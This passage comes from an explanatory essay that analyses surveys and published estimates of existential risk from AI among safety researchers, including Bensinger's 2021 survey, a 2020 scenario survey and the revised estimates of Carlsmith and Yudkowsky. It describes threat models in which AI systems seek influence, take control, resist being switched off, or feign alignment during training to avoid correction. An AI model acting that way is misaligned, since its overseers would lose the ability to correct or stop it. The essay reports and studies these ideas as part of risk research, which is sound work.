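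Two respondents commented on change over time. An OpenAI researcher with about six years in the field, who answered 10% and 30%, had thought about similar questions for years and noticed that their numbers had not changed significantly in the last two. The researcher who answered 10% and 5% said the 5% was partly anchored on their statements from a year or two earlier and perhaps needed updating. Both periods overlap with the main criticisms of the classical argument, but neither respondent said whether they found those criticisms persuasive.

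### The prediction from 2017

In September 2017, after conversations with people inside and outside MIRI, Bensinger wrote down a prediction about the views of safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind. He predicted that at least 80% of them would give a probability above 10% to an outcome in which researchers fail to solve some technical safety problem and the future permanently loses much of its value as a result. He considered this outcome reasonably close to the one in the research question of his 2021 survey.

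In 2021, 19 respondents named one of those organisations and described themselves as technical or strategy researchers. Eleven of them (58%) answered the research question with a probability above 10%, including 10 of the 15 technical researchers (67%). Bensinger thought the shortfall at least partly reflected shifts in the field since 2017, but he also took it as a reason to doubt his original claim.

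The 2021 result doesn't show whether the field's views had changed since 2017, because Bensinger's 2017 claim was a guess about what other people would say. If 80% of them held that view in 2017, the field had become more optimistic by 2021. If 58% did, nothing had changed, and if 45% did, the field had become more worried. The commenter who offered the bet thought the claim had probably been false in 2017 too, though with less confidence.

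The little evidence about FHI gives no sign of a steep fall in its staff's estimates. Based on a photograph from 2014, Bensinger accepted that most of the staff at that time would probably have put the chance of extinction caused by artificial general intelligence below 10%. FHI's median for the research question in 2021 was 10%, but that question covered a broader event than extinction, and the staff had changed in the meantime.

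The shortfall also depends on where Bensinger put the threshold. Ten per cent was the most common answer to the research question, given by five of the eight researchers who did not exceed 10%. If he had predicted that 80% would say "10% or more", he would have been right, since 16 of the 19 did. His prediction would also have been very close on the misalignment question, where 15 of the 19 gave more than 10%.

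The result looks quite different without MIRI. All five MIRI respondents were above 10%, compared with six of the other 14. In the 2021 discussion, Bensinger had said he would be very surprised if most researchers outside MIRI had probabilities between 1% and 10%, but eight of those 14 did. So he seems to have overestimated how worried people at the other organisations were in 2021, whatever they had believed four years earlier.

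### The overall figures from August 2020

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reported scenario shares, but Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett had also asked their respondents in August 2020 for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. One of the organisers gave those overall estimates in the discussion of Bensinger's results.

| Survey | Event | Mean | Median |
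|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Existential catastrophe from any AI cause, no time limit | 23% | 10% |
| August 2020 | The same within 50 years | 12% | 5% |
| August 2020 | The same with no time limit, if longtermists and their allies did no more safety or governance work | 32% | 25% |
| May 2021 | Drastic loss of value from too little technical safety research | 30% | 20% |
| May 2021 | Drastic loss of value because AI systems do not do what their deployers intended | 40% | 30% |

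The 2020 definition was broad enough to cover every existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This included wars, misuse, and futures in which people survive but use AI so badly that they fall far short of what was possible. The organisers also meant to include a nuclear war that well-designed AI would have prevented, though they admitted that respondents may not have read the question that way.

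The 2020 question covers more than misaligned AI, so, quirks of wording aside, a person with consistent views should give it at least as high a probability as Bensinger's misalignment question. Yet the median answer to the 2020 question was a third of the median answer to Bensinger's.

A later survey of machine-learning researchers, most of whom did not work on safety, produced a similar contradiction. Their median was 10% for humans losing control of AI, with extinction or similarly severe disempowerment as the result, but only 5% for extinction from AI in general. This may be partly because different people answered the two questions. Most respondents in 2020 and 2021 were also different people, so no individual need have given contradictory estimates.

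### Why the broader question received the lower answer

The most obvious explanation is that MIRI employees made up a larger share of respondents in 2021. Five of the 27 people who named an employer that year worked there, or 19%, compared with 1 of 43 in 2020. The 2021 answers to the misalignment question can show how much this matters.

| Respondents | Number | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
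| All who gave single figures in 2021 | 43 | 40% | 30% |
| Without those who named MIRI | 38 | 35% | 30% |
| Only those who named another organisation | 22 | 28% | 26% |
| Only governance and strategy researchers | 10 | 32% | 17% |
| All respondents in August 2020, broader question | 75 | 23% | 10% |

Some people who named no employer may also have worked at MIRI, so the third row excludes everyone who named none. The mean is then within five percentage points of the 2020 figure. MIRI respondents can therefore explain much of the gap between the means, but hardly any of the gap between the medians. Half of the 2020 respondents gave 10% or less, but few people outside MIRI did in 2021.

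Both surveys went to MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, but Clarke and his colleagues also included several groups that work on governance or on many kinds of global risk, while Bensinger included OpenAI and DeepMind. OpenAI's respondents were less worried than average and nobody gave DeepMind as their affiliation, so the company researchers do not explain why the 2021 figures were higher. The governance groups might help explain why the 2020 figures were lower, since governance and strategy researchers also gave a lower median in Bensinger's survey. Their median of 17% is still above 10%, but it comes from only ten people.

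The surveys also differed in how people answered. Bensinger asked for a probability, while respondents in 2020 chose from a list that began at 0.0001% and had 14 options below 10% but only two above 90%. Bensinger thought this would make low answers seem normal, although he doubted that putting them first had much effect. The explanation fits the pattern of the results, because having so many low options could lead someone to answer 7% instead of 15%, which would lower the median, while barely affecting someone at 90%. But nobody tested this by randomly assigning the two formats within one group.

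The wording may have mattered just as much. The organiser who supplied the 2020 figures pointed out that a drastically less valuable future sounds more likely than an existential catastrophe, and that some people take "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction even when the survey defines it more broadly. Readers of Bensinger's results also disagreed about how large a loss counts as drastic. Bensinger thought losing a tenth of humanity's potential would qualify, while Toby Ord's definition requires losing most of it.

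Suppose a researcher expects a 10% chance that misaligned AI destroys almost everything of value and a further 20% chance that it destroys a fifth of humanity's potential. They should answer 10% under Ord's definition and 30% under Bensinger's. These are the medians of the two surveys, so the different definitions could in principle explain the gap. Bensinger doubted that the threshold mattered much, because many of the disasters people had in mind would destroy nearly everything, but he said he would probably specify a numerical threshold if he ran the survey again.

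Bensinger also warned that his views could have influenced the answers. Respondents knew that he worked at MIRI and thought the risk was high, and some had followed the forum argument that led to the survey. They may have anchored on what they read there or wanted to please him. He found that people who received the survey early, in the middle or late responded at nearly the same rate, around 29%, but response rates cannot show whether the answers were biased.

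Nonresponse could have had a larger effect than any of this. Only 38% of Bensinger's 117 recipients replied, compared with 56% of those contacted in 2020. If all 73 nonrespondents would have answered 10% to the misalignment question, the median for the whole group would have been 10%. There is no reason to think their answers would have been so uniform, but people with high estimates wrote more comments on their answers and may also have been more eager to reply.

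Even if everyone had responded, the results would still be affected by self-selection, because someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe has less reason to spend a career preventing one. Another commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* objected to citing Bensinger's results without mentioning this. Self-selection makes any survey of safety researchers weak evidence of how large the risk is. It matters less for a study of what those researchers believe, unless critics who lost their concern left the field and were therefore missing from the later surveys.

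Finally, researchers may have become more worried between August 2020 and May 2021. But it would be remarkable for the median to triple in nine months, and the differences in samples, wording and answer format are enough to explain the gap without a real change in opinion. If the two surveys were treated as a trend, they would imply that pessimism increased greatly after the criticism.

### Estimates that researchers gave in public

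Michael Aird, a researcher who worked with the think tank Convergence Analysis, had been collecting published estimates of existential risk since 2020. Because he knew that people copy each other's numbers, his post *Database of existential risk estimates* began with a blank copy of the spreadsheet for readers to fill in before they looked at anyone else's answers.

The AI figures in Aird's database (2020) ranged from 0.05% to 50%. James Fodor gave the lowest, in a reply to Ord that covered only unaligned AI over the next century. Buck Shlegeris gave the highest, for an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Ord put unaligned AI at about 10% by 2120. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median of 5% for extinction by 2100, and machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2017 gave the same median for an extremely bad outcome.

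When Bensinger published his results, Aird compared them with about fifteen earlier estimates and found that they ranked roughly fourth highest. This surprised him because he expected the average of 44 people to be near the middle, especially as many of the earlier estimates came from staff at the same organisations. He had predicted a mean of 14% and a median of 6% for the research question, both less than half the actual results. He correctly predicted that MIRI's estimates would be far above everyone else's.

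One possible reason is that pessimists keep quiet. Bensinger suggested that someone who calls a danger unlikely but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a prophet of doom. Pessimists may also fear causing a panic, or being accused of it. A participant in the 2020 survey recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65% when they expected respected colleagues to say 10%, but they gave their real estimate anyway.

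Aird pointed out that if this were the whole explanation, anonymous surveys should produce higher numbers than public statements, yet three earlier anonymous surveys had given lower numbers than Bensinger's. Two of these are weak counterexamples, because one was from 2008 and the other was of machine-learning researchers in general. His objection therefore relies mostly on the August 2020 survey, whose low median could be due to its wording or list of options. Aird remained confused about the difference.

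If pessimists do keep quiet, the estimates of named researchers are probably more optimistic than those of the field as a whole. Most researchers whose estimates are known in detail, such as Shah, Christiano and Garfinkel, gave answers well below Bensinger's medians. Someone relying on these estimates alone could conclude that the critics' doubts had made low estimates normal, when many of their colleagues still privately held high ones.

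The fifteen opinions in the database also cannot be treated as independent. Aird warned that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's figures or talked with one another at length.

Aird's database contains a rare pair of estimates from one person. In a 2014 interview, Stuart Armstrong of FHI gave several figures for the chance that humanity would not survive AI, which Aird recorded as 33%, 40% or 50%. *xrisk questions*, a later copy of the database, has a further estimate of 5% to 30%, and Aird's notes describe the 2014 figures as notably higher than Armstrong's 2020 estimate. Armstrong's estimate may have fallen over the years in which the criticism appeared, but he said in 2014 that his number fluctuated a lot, and the 5% to 30% range came with the remark that it depended on how one phrased the problem. Aird thought that Armstrong either had become somewhat more optimistic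 or had no stable belief.

In his notes on Shah, by contrast, Aird interpreted a 2020 comment as raising Shah's estimate for misaligned AI from about 5% to about 9%, because Shah had become more pessimistic about sudden takeoff. By November 2021, however, Shah was giving 5% again, so either he had reversed the change or the higher figure had only been a passing recalculation.

### Surveys after 2022

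Bensinger described his survey as a one-off, and nobody appears to have put his questions to the same organisations since. The nearest equivalent comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk research. In February 2026, 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100.

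These estimates are similar to those of 2021, but they are for a different outcome. The published description of that outcome does not mention AI, so a catastrophe caused by an engineered disease would count too. A future in which people keep control but waste most of their potential would count as a drastic loss in Bensinger's survey, but not as the extinction or disempowerment asked about in 2026. The deadline probably made less difference, because the attendees' median date for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence was 2033. Summit organisers choose whom to invite, so the people who answered in 2026 may have been more or less worried than the staff of the organisations Bensinger contacted in 2021.

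Much larger surveys exist, including one from 2023 of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, but few of those researchers would have based an estimate on the classical argument.

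## Whether the risk was moved to other causes: the 2020 scenario survey

Bensinger's survey measured how worried researchers were, but not which catastrophe scenarios they feared. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had asked about scenarios nine months earlier, in an August 2020 survey sent to 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents gave a scenario share to each of five scenarios and to a sixth option that covered all others. A scenario share is the probability that a scenario occurred, given that an AI catastrophe has happened.

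The organisers ran the survey because critics had challenged the classical scenario and most of the alternatives existed only as blog posts. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, published in June 2021, said it was no longer clear which scenarios experts found most plausible.

### The five scenarios

The first scenario was the classical one, in which a single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. The organisers called it "Superintelligence" and later regretted the name, because Bostrom's book of that title describes many other scenarios too.

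Two more scenarios came from Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which he wrote to replace the "stereotyped image" of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. In Part 1, people cannot directly measure what they want, such as safety, so they use AI to improve something they can measure, such as the number of reported crimes. This works tolerably while the systems are weak, but more capable systems find ways to improve the number without improving what people want. In Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, for example, a robot policeman makes it harder for people to report crimes and then hides this.

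Anyone who refuses to use such systems falls behind competitors who do, so the systems gradually take over more of the economy and government. Humanity may survive, but it permanently loses influence over its future, without any identifiable moment when this happens. Christiano said on AXRP that people could not reverse this kind of delegation because, once they had handed their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they would have no other way to get it done, and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop them from taking it back.

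Part 2 ends more abruptly:

1. Training favours systems that score well on whatever developers measure.
2. A system that wants influence for its own sake also scores well, because a weak system gains influence by pleasing its overseers.
3. Developers therefore deploy many such systems alongside ones that work as intended.
4. As the systems grow more powerful, some of them gain more by disobeying. People see alarming failures, such as an AI-run company stealing the money it manages, but they depend on the systems too much to switch them off.
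5. During a crisis, one system does something catastrophic. This causes other systems to fail, and people never regain control.

This scenario resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, except that it involves many systems and people get some warning. *Threat Model Literature Review*, which compares several such stories, rates it as plausible but notes that Christiano explains why an influence-seeking system would do well in training without explaining why training would produce one. It adds that he does not explain why governments would not keep people in charge of the armed forces, who could then resist a takeover.

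In the fourth scenario, AI leads to a war in which people deliberately cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. For example, a country might attack first because it expects AI to give its rival an unbeatable army. The fifth scenario is intentional misuse of AI outside such a war, perhaps by terrorists who design a biological weapon or by a dictator who makes his rule permanent. An overview by the Center on Long-Term Risk uses "misuse" for any catastrophe that results from human decisions rather than from an AI system acting autonomously, and lists biological weapons and cyberattacks as the main near-term concerns.

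### How respondents divided the risk

Respondents did not clearly favour any one scenario. The median share for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. For the classical scenario, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other scenarios". The six medians add up to less than 100% because a few people gave very high answers for each scenario, which raises the mean much more than the median.

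Although the medians were similar, most respondents thought some scenarios were likelier than others. Nearly two-thirds gave at least three scenarios 10% or less, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. On average, answers for the classical scenario were 13 percentage points away from the mean. That is roughly half the distance, about 28 points, that would result if respondents had split evenly into six groups, each certain of a different option.

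Respondents were also unsure of their own answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about fair dice). Confidence was this low even though the organisers had asked them to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

The median respondent gave a combined 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control: the classical one and both parts of *What failure looks like*. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because at least a few respondents who described an "other" scenario described a variation on one of these three. By 2020, then, researchers still attributed at least half of the risk to misaligned AI, but most no longer expected it to take control in the classical way.

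Astral Codex Ten reported that policy researchers gave somewhat higher shares to war and misuse, while technical researchers gave more to misaligned AI. The exact figures were hard to read from the graphs but seemed to be about 10% against 15%. If the difference is real, an influx of policy researchers would by itself lower the average share given to the classical scenario. The same post described it as surprising that war and misuse did not rank higher, since people could use fairly modest AI to destroy the world before anyone built a superintelligent system.

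### The 69% who lowered their estimate

The organisers also asked whether respondents had changed their minds, and reported that 69% had lowered their probability for the classical scenario since their first year in AI safety or governance. That is about 52 people, if everyone answered. This result is the closest thing to a measurement of how the field's views changed in these years. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists only one other survey of safety and governance specialists, Bensinger's, and he did not ask about changes of mind.

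The published results give only a one-sentence paraphrase of the question, so it is unclear which probability respondents had lowered. It could be the scenario's share of the risk, like the other scenario probabilities in the results, or the probability that the scenario will ever happen.

The first possibility is that the classical route's share of the total risk fell. Peter, an invented respondent, began his career with a 15% probability of catastrophe by the classical route and 5% by all other routes, so the classical share of his total was 75%. By 2020 that share had halved to 37.5%. The table shows three ways this could have happened.

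| | Classical route | Other routes | Total | Classical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter's first year | 15% | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| 2020, if he lost faith in the classical route and became more hopeful | 3% | 5% | 8% | 37.5% |
| 2020, if he moved risk from the classical route to others | 7.5% | 12.5% | 20% | 37.5% |
| 2020, if he only became more worried about other routes | 15% | 25% | 40% | 37.5% |

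Peter would be among the 69% in all three cases. In the last case, he believes in the classical scenario as much as he always did but is twice as worried about AI. A fall in the share therefore cannot show whether the critics made him more hopeful, changed what he feared, or had no effect on him.

The organisers similarly warned that respondents might have come to expect other scenarios to happen *first*, without finding a fast takeoff or the other classical premises any less plausible.

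The word "first" matters if the question was about the probability that the scenario will ever happen. Suppose Peter thinks there is a 15% chance of a sudden AI takeover if no other AI catastrophe happens before it. At the start of his career, he puts the chance of an earlier catastrophe at 5%, so he gives the classical scenario 15% of 95%, or about 14%. If he later raises the chance of an earlier catastrophe to 40%, his estimate for the classical scenario falls to 15% of 60%, or 9%, but his estimate of the total risk rises from 19% to 49%. On this reading too, he could truthfully say that he had lowered his estimate for the classical scenario while becoming much more afraid of AI.

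Someone's total can also change while the shares stay the same. In the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke said he expected some kinds of cooperation to make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. A person who became more hopeful about cooperation might halve the probability of every route, which would also halve their total. If the question was about shares, they would not be among the 69%.

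There are other reasons to be careful with the figure. It counts every reduction equally, so a drop from 50% to 45% counts as much as one from 90% to 5%. It also depends on people remembering what they believed in their first year, which even Garfinkel found hard. That first year could have been 2005 for one respondent and 2019 for another, and someone who started in 2019 would have met the classical argument and its critics at about the same time.

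The classical scenario's share of the risk was likely to decline somewhat even without any criticism. According to the organisers, almost all of the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. A person who joined the field in 2014 may have had only one detailed scenario to think about, so any share they later gave to others probably came mostly from the classical one.

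We could still infer something about the total risk from a very steep fall in the classical share. A hypothetical respondent, Ana, gave a total risk of 10% in 2020, the survey's median, and a classical share of 10%. She thus attributed 1 percentage point to the classical route and 9 to the others. Suppose her classical share had been 80% when she started.

- If her estimate for the other routes had always been 9 points, she must have started with 36 points on the classical route and a total of 45%.
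- If her total had started at 20%, she must have had 16 points on the classical route and 4 on the others. Her total has halved, but the other routes have more than doubled.
- If her total had always been 10%, she must have had 8 points on the classical route and 2 on the others, and she has moved 7 points from one to the other.

So unless Ana was once extremely pessimistic, she must have become more worried about other routes. If many respondents started with shares like hers, at least some of the risk probably moved to other causes. But the organisers did not publish anyone's starting share, and a respondent who went from 15% to 10% could have done so without becoming more worried about other routes.

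### Which premises the other routes keep

If researchers shifted some of their probability of catastrophe to other causes, they had better reason to do so for causes that avoid the objections to the classical argument. The table shows how much each cause depends on the three disputed premises.

| Route | Needs a sudden jump in capability | Needs AI systems that pursue goals | Needs a small error in the goal to be ruinous |
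|---|---|---|---|
| Classical scenario | Yes | Yes | Yes, in its original form |
| *What failure looks like*, Part 1 | No | Yes | Partly |
| *What failure looks like*, Part 2 | No | Yes | No |
| War | No | No | No |
| Misuse | No | No | No |

Both parts of *What failure looks like* require goal-directed systems, though not the sudden jump, which Christiano had himself argued against. The systems in Part 1 are general and actively pursue the measures people give them, although readers can easily mistake them for narrow tools. If Drexler was right that a collection of services with limited tasks can do the same work as general systems, Christiano's stories become less likely along with Bostrom's.

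Part 1 still relies partly on value fragility, because its systems' goals are fairly close to what people want and the harm comes from pursuing them with great skill and little correction. In Part 2, the systems seek influence, which is far from what people intended, so showing that small errors in goals are harmless would barely weaken that scenario.

Some supporters of the classical scenario had made the same change. Yudkowsky came to worry less about a machine that faithfully pursues a badly written goal and more about one that picks up an arbitrary goal during training. The survey described the classical system only as having "goals that are hostile to humanity", which fits both kinds of machine. A respondent who had changed their view in this way would have had no reason to report a lower probability.

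Carlsmith meant his six premises to apply whether one system or many took over, and whether takeoff was sudden or gradual, as long as misaligned systems sought power. If a researcher moved 5 percentage points from the classical scenario to Part 2, the risk Carlsmith was measuring would therefore stay the same. If the researcher moved those 5 points to war or misuse instead, that risk would fall by 5 points, but the total risk from AI would not. The researcher's answer to Bensinger's misalignment question would probably fall too, and someone comparing it with an older answer might think the researcher had become more hopeful.

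The "other" category had the highest median, and most of the scenarios respondents described there had no public write-up. Two kinds of story that do not fit neatly into the five named scenarios keep some of the classical premises and drop others.

The first keeps the idea that a single system or project comes to dominate the world, but drops the sudden jump. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, argued that a gradual takeoff could still lead to such dominance. If AI makes progress a hundred times faster, a one-year lead over rivals would be as large as a hundred-year lead today. But rivals may also be able to copy or steal new ideas a hundred times faster, and then staying a year ahead would be as hard as staying a century ahead is now. The argument works only if AI speeds up research more than the spread of ideas, which is plausible because the spread depends partly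 on people and institutions.

The second kind does not involve a single dominant system. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* appeared in March 2021, seven months after the survey, so it cannot have influenced the answers. Critch tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction, although no single person or machine causes it. In one, companies automate their work step by step and increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside, including from people.

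Critch blames the competition between the companies. He calls it a robust agent-agnostic process, one that continues in much the same way whichever agents carry it out. If one company refused on principle to automate, another would take its customers. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the idea, explained, writing as tkgilbert, that one should look at the structure of a market, including its monopolies, regulators and unions, before what particular firms do.

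Another of Critch's stories combines this with a sudden jump in AI capability. Several AI systems become superintelligent within a few months, and each takes charge of an industry. Life is wonderful for people in the first year, and many get free housing and food. By the second year, they depend entirely on the systems and can no longer resist them. The systems divide up the Earth and the space above it to avoid fighting one another, and keep producing until there is too little farmland, drinking water or oxygen for humans to survive. Someone who found this more likely than Bostrom's version would have lowered their estimate for the classical scenario but still believed in a fast takeoff.

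Critch's stories may still depend on misaligned AI. One reply to his post pointed out that a company whose AI served its shareholders would be just as automated and efficient as the others. It would make the same trades and spend the profits on what the shareholders wanted, which leaves it unclear why they would die. The stories need either systems that do not serve their owners, which would make them similar to *What failure looks like*, or some harm that no owner can prevent alone, such as air pollution. Clarke later classified the production web as the first kind, because its systems maximise production regardless of whether people approve. If he is right, a critic who doubted that AI systems would acquire harmful goals should also have lowered the probability they gave to Critch's stories.

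### What the organisers thought had gone wrong

Clarke wrote in October 2021 that many of the survey's questions had asked for precise probabilities of vaguely defined things. Two respondents could understand a scenario differently, and so answer different questions, without the organisers noticing. He thought the organisers should have asked more open questions, or perhaps held interviews.

Several respondents also complained that the scenarios overlapped. If a war left governments too weak to stop their AI systems from seizing control, for example, one person might count that as war and another as Part 2 of *What failure looks like*. When the organisers tested the survey on colleagues before it went out, one would ask them to make the scenarios mutually exclusive and the next would ask them to undo the change. Schuett told readers to treat the results only as an indication of which scenarios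 people found most plausible.

The organisers had not decided in advance which hypotheses to test. Clarke admitted that he had mostly hoped interesting patterns would emerge from the data, and that an earlier set of conclusions was flawed. The lack of preset hypotheses makes the comparisons between scenarios less reliable, since anyone who looks through enough results will find some that seem striking by chance. It affects the 69% less, because that figure counts answers to one question and is far enough above half that chance is unlikely to explain it.

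The survey also asked which "general" and "specific" arguments motivated people to work on AI risk, which might have helped explain the 69%. Some respondents rejected the distinction and others misunderstood it, so the organisers could draw no clear conclusions. The three organisers had also promised that only they would see the individual answers. With those answers, they could multiply each respondent's overall probability by the share for each scenario to calculate how much risk that person assigned to it in August 2020. They could not do the same for the respondent's first year in the field, because they had asked for the overall probability only once.

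## Researchers whose estimates rose or stayed high

Carlsmith is one of the few researchers who answered the same question about catastrophe on two known dates. In April 2021, when he made his report public, he put the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. In May 2022, he added a note raising his estimate to above 10%. He had considered the main criticisms of the classical argument before giving the first estimate, so they did not keep him from later doubling it.

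### Why Carlsmith raised his estimate

The note gave no reason, but Carlsmith explained the change a year later in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Fairly soon after releasing the report, he noticed that the 5% fitted badly with the 65% chance he had given that people would be able to build the dangerous kind of system by 2070. Dividing 5% by 65% implied about an 8% risk of catastrophe once such systems existed, and a 92% chance that humanity would be fine. He then imagined facing perhaps billions of machines that outperformed people at science, strategy and persuasion, and expected to be a good deal more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant.

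He attributed this correction of his old estimate to a gap between what he believed when he reasoned about AI and what felt real to him, rather than to any new argument. When someone from the Future of Humanity Institute first told him about AI risk, in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later found Bostrom's book strong enough to take seriously but still couldn't picture the danger. A passer-by at the institute's office suggested "whirling knives" when he asked one night how to imagine AI killing everyone.

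For years Carlsmith treated his lack of fear as a sign that the arguments might be wrong. By 2023 he gave it less weight, because his feelings kept reacting to events he had already predicted. That April, for example, he saw a paper in which 25 artificial agents lived in a simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party. He immediately felt it was more likely that we live in a simulation. But a friend had told him months earlier that such agents were coming, and he had not doubted it, so the paper should hardly have affected his view.

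The fear people feel when a danger is close can also mislead them. Carlsmith gives the example of a person with a phobia of flying, who knows that a crash will seem more likely once she is on the plane and should not raise her estimate in advance. He thought AI was different because his future self would have much more information, but he called this a judgement call. His expected fear is weak evidence that AI is dangerous. The 8% came from five answers he had thought about separately, and anyone who overrides it because it feels too low should be able to say which answer was wrong.

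He had already told Lifland that he might raise one premise, Disempowerment. To reach a total of 10% by changing only that premise, he would have had to raise its probability from 40% to about 78%.

Shorter timelines could not have produced the whole increase. Even if Carlsmith had become certain that the systems would be feasible by 2070, his other estimates would have given a total of only 7.9%, so he must also have come to think the systems more dangerous. The two changes could be connected, since one of his reasons for hope in 2021 was that fifty years is a long time to work on alignment. But he did not name an earlier arrival date as a reason for the revision.

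| Possible cause of the increase | Evidence in Carlsmith's case |
|---|---|
| Changed premise | He was considering a higher probability for Disempowerment |
| Shorter timelines | He did not give this as a reason, and it could not account for the whole increase without a change in some other answer |
| Correction of an earlier error | He said that 5% was too low given his own 65% for Timelines |

Carlsmith also checked the revision against a rule of probability. A person with consistent beliefs should never think her estimate is more than 50% likely to double later, or more than 10% likely to grow tenfold. Suppose her estimate is 5% and she sees a 60% chance that it will rise to 10% or more. Her average future estimate is then at least 6%, so her current estimate should already be that high. By this rule, Carlsmith in 2021 should have thought his estimate was less likely than not to double.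 He allowed that he might have since received enough worrying evidence to justify the increase, but he offered the simpler explanation that he had been wrong.

### What better models and shorter timelines can explain

Much of the 2023 essay concerns language models released after Carlsmith revised his estimate. He became more worried at a gut level because of GPT-4 and other models of that time, the open race between Google and Microsoft, and the threatening messages that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sent to some users. These developments can't have caused the revision, which he announced in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

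Carlsmith also doubted that the new models should have changed his considered view very much. By 2020 at the latest, researchers had published scaling laws, which describe how language models improve as developers add data and computing power. He knew about these and expected fast progress. GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year, was strong evidence for anyone who had doubted that larger models would keep getting better, but much weaker evidence about whether a capable system would turn against people.

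One commenter on the essay remembered the period differently. In 2018 OpenAI had reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate a single run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, so some people argued that progress must soon stall unless very advanced AI arrived first. The commenter put the true doubling time at roughly six to ten months. Over seven years, computing power would grow about 27 million times at the reported rate, but only about 1,400 times if it doubled every eight months. Someone who learned of the slower rate could reasonably expect progress to last longer, and could also conclude that researchers were getting better results from each unit of computing power than previously thought.

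Shorter timelines can raise an estimate without any change in how dangerous someone thinks AI is. Carlsmith illustrates this with an example from Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a "no waterfall" sign one mile ahead. If you pass that point without seeing the sign, your risk rises to 10%, though you have learned nothing about the waterfall's size.

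A researcher can accept a criticism of the classical argument and still end up with a higher estimate of catastrophe. Tomas, for example, is an invented researcher who estimates the risk of catastrophe by 2070.

| | Chance that very advanced AI arrives by 2070 | Chance of catastrophe if it does | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| After he reads the critics | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| After he sees GPT-3 | 90% | 10% | 9% |

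The critics convinced Tomas that the danger was half as great as he had thought, yet his published estimate rose from 8% to 9%. Anyone who saw only those two totals would think the critics had failed to persuade him. If the question had set no time limit, and he had always been sure that such AI would arrive eventually, his answer would have fallen from 20% to 10%.

### Which premises Yudkowsky kept

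Yudkowsky also became more pessimistic in these years. On 1 April 2022 he published a post, now usually called "Death with Dignity", in which he wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and should at least try to fail with more dignity. The title was an April Fools' joke, but he meant the pessimism seriously. He recalled fighting hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, and by 2022 he described it as close to zero.

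Part of the reason was a lack of research progress. MIRI had already announced in December 2020 that the research effort it began in 2017 had largely failed. A failed attempt to solve the problem could easily add more to Yudkowsky's pessimism than a critic would take away by finding a flaw in the classical argument.

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky set out his case in a long list, *AGI Ruin*. By then he had dropped or weakened some parts of the classical argument, at least as critics usually described it.

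| Part of the classical argument | Yudkowsky's position in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | He still thought rapid gains in capability likely |
| One system dominates the world | He did not need this, because he expected several superintelligent systems to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out |
| Goal-directedness | He kept this premise |
| Value fragility | He still believed that human values were too complicated to teach an AI at the first attempt, but said that survival did not require an exact match |

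He would gladly accept a powerful AI that carried out one great engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He was not asking for proofs of safety, and he thought the problem was solvable in principle. He guessed that if people had a textbook from a century in the future, they could build a safe superintelligence in about six months.

Yudkowsky thought most of the danger lay in what he called the first critical try, when an AI first becomes able to kill everyone. If developers have made a serious mistake by then, they cannot learn from it and try again. The problem remains even if AI improves gradually, because some system must still be the first that is strong enough to kill everyone, a difficulty that Shah also acknowledged in 2025.

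A jump in capability would make things worse because many safeguards could fail at once. Yudkowsky's evidence, as given in MIRI's later edited version of *AGI Ruin*, came from human evolution. Natural selection had shaped people to leave descendants, and for tens of thousands of years they mostly behaved accordingly. Then technology advanced very quickly and people invented contraception. Yudkowsky thought it reckless to ignore the only known case of an optimisation process producing general intelligence. But it is only one case, and developers, unlike natural selection, can inspect their results and change their methods when something goes wrong.

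Yudkowsky's case relies more heavily on goal-directedness. He described two ways to make a very capable AI safe. Developers could build one that wants exactly what people want, which he considered hopeless at the first attempt because human values are so complex. Or they could build one that has different goals but still lets people correct it or switch it off. He thought this ran against the nature of any system that plans to achieve things, because an AI cannot carry out its plans once it is switched off. MIRI had looked for a mathematical description of an agent that would allow its own shutdown without trying to bring it about, and had not found one. If Drexler was right about collections of limited services, developers might not need either kind of agent.

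### A hidden goal that training produces

The most important new support for concern was an argument that Evan Hubinger and several colleagues published in 2019, which Carlsmith listed among the newer ideas he wanted his report to take into account. It concerns deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training because it wants to avoid correction. The reasoning goes like this:

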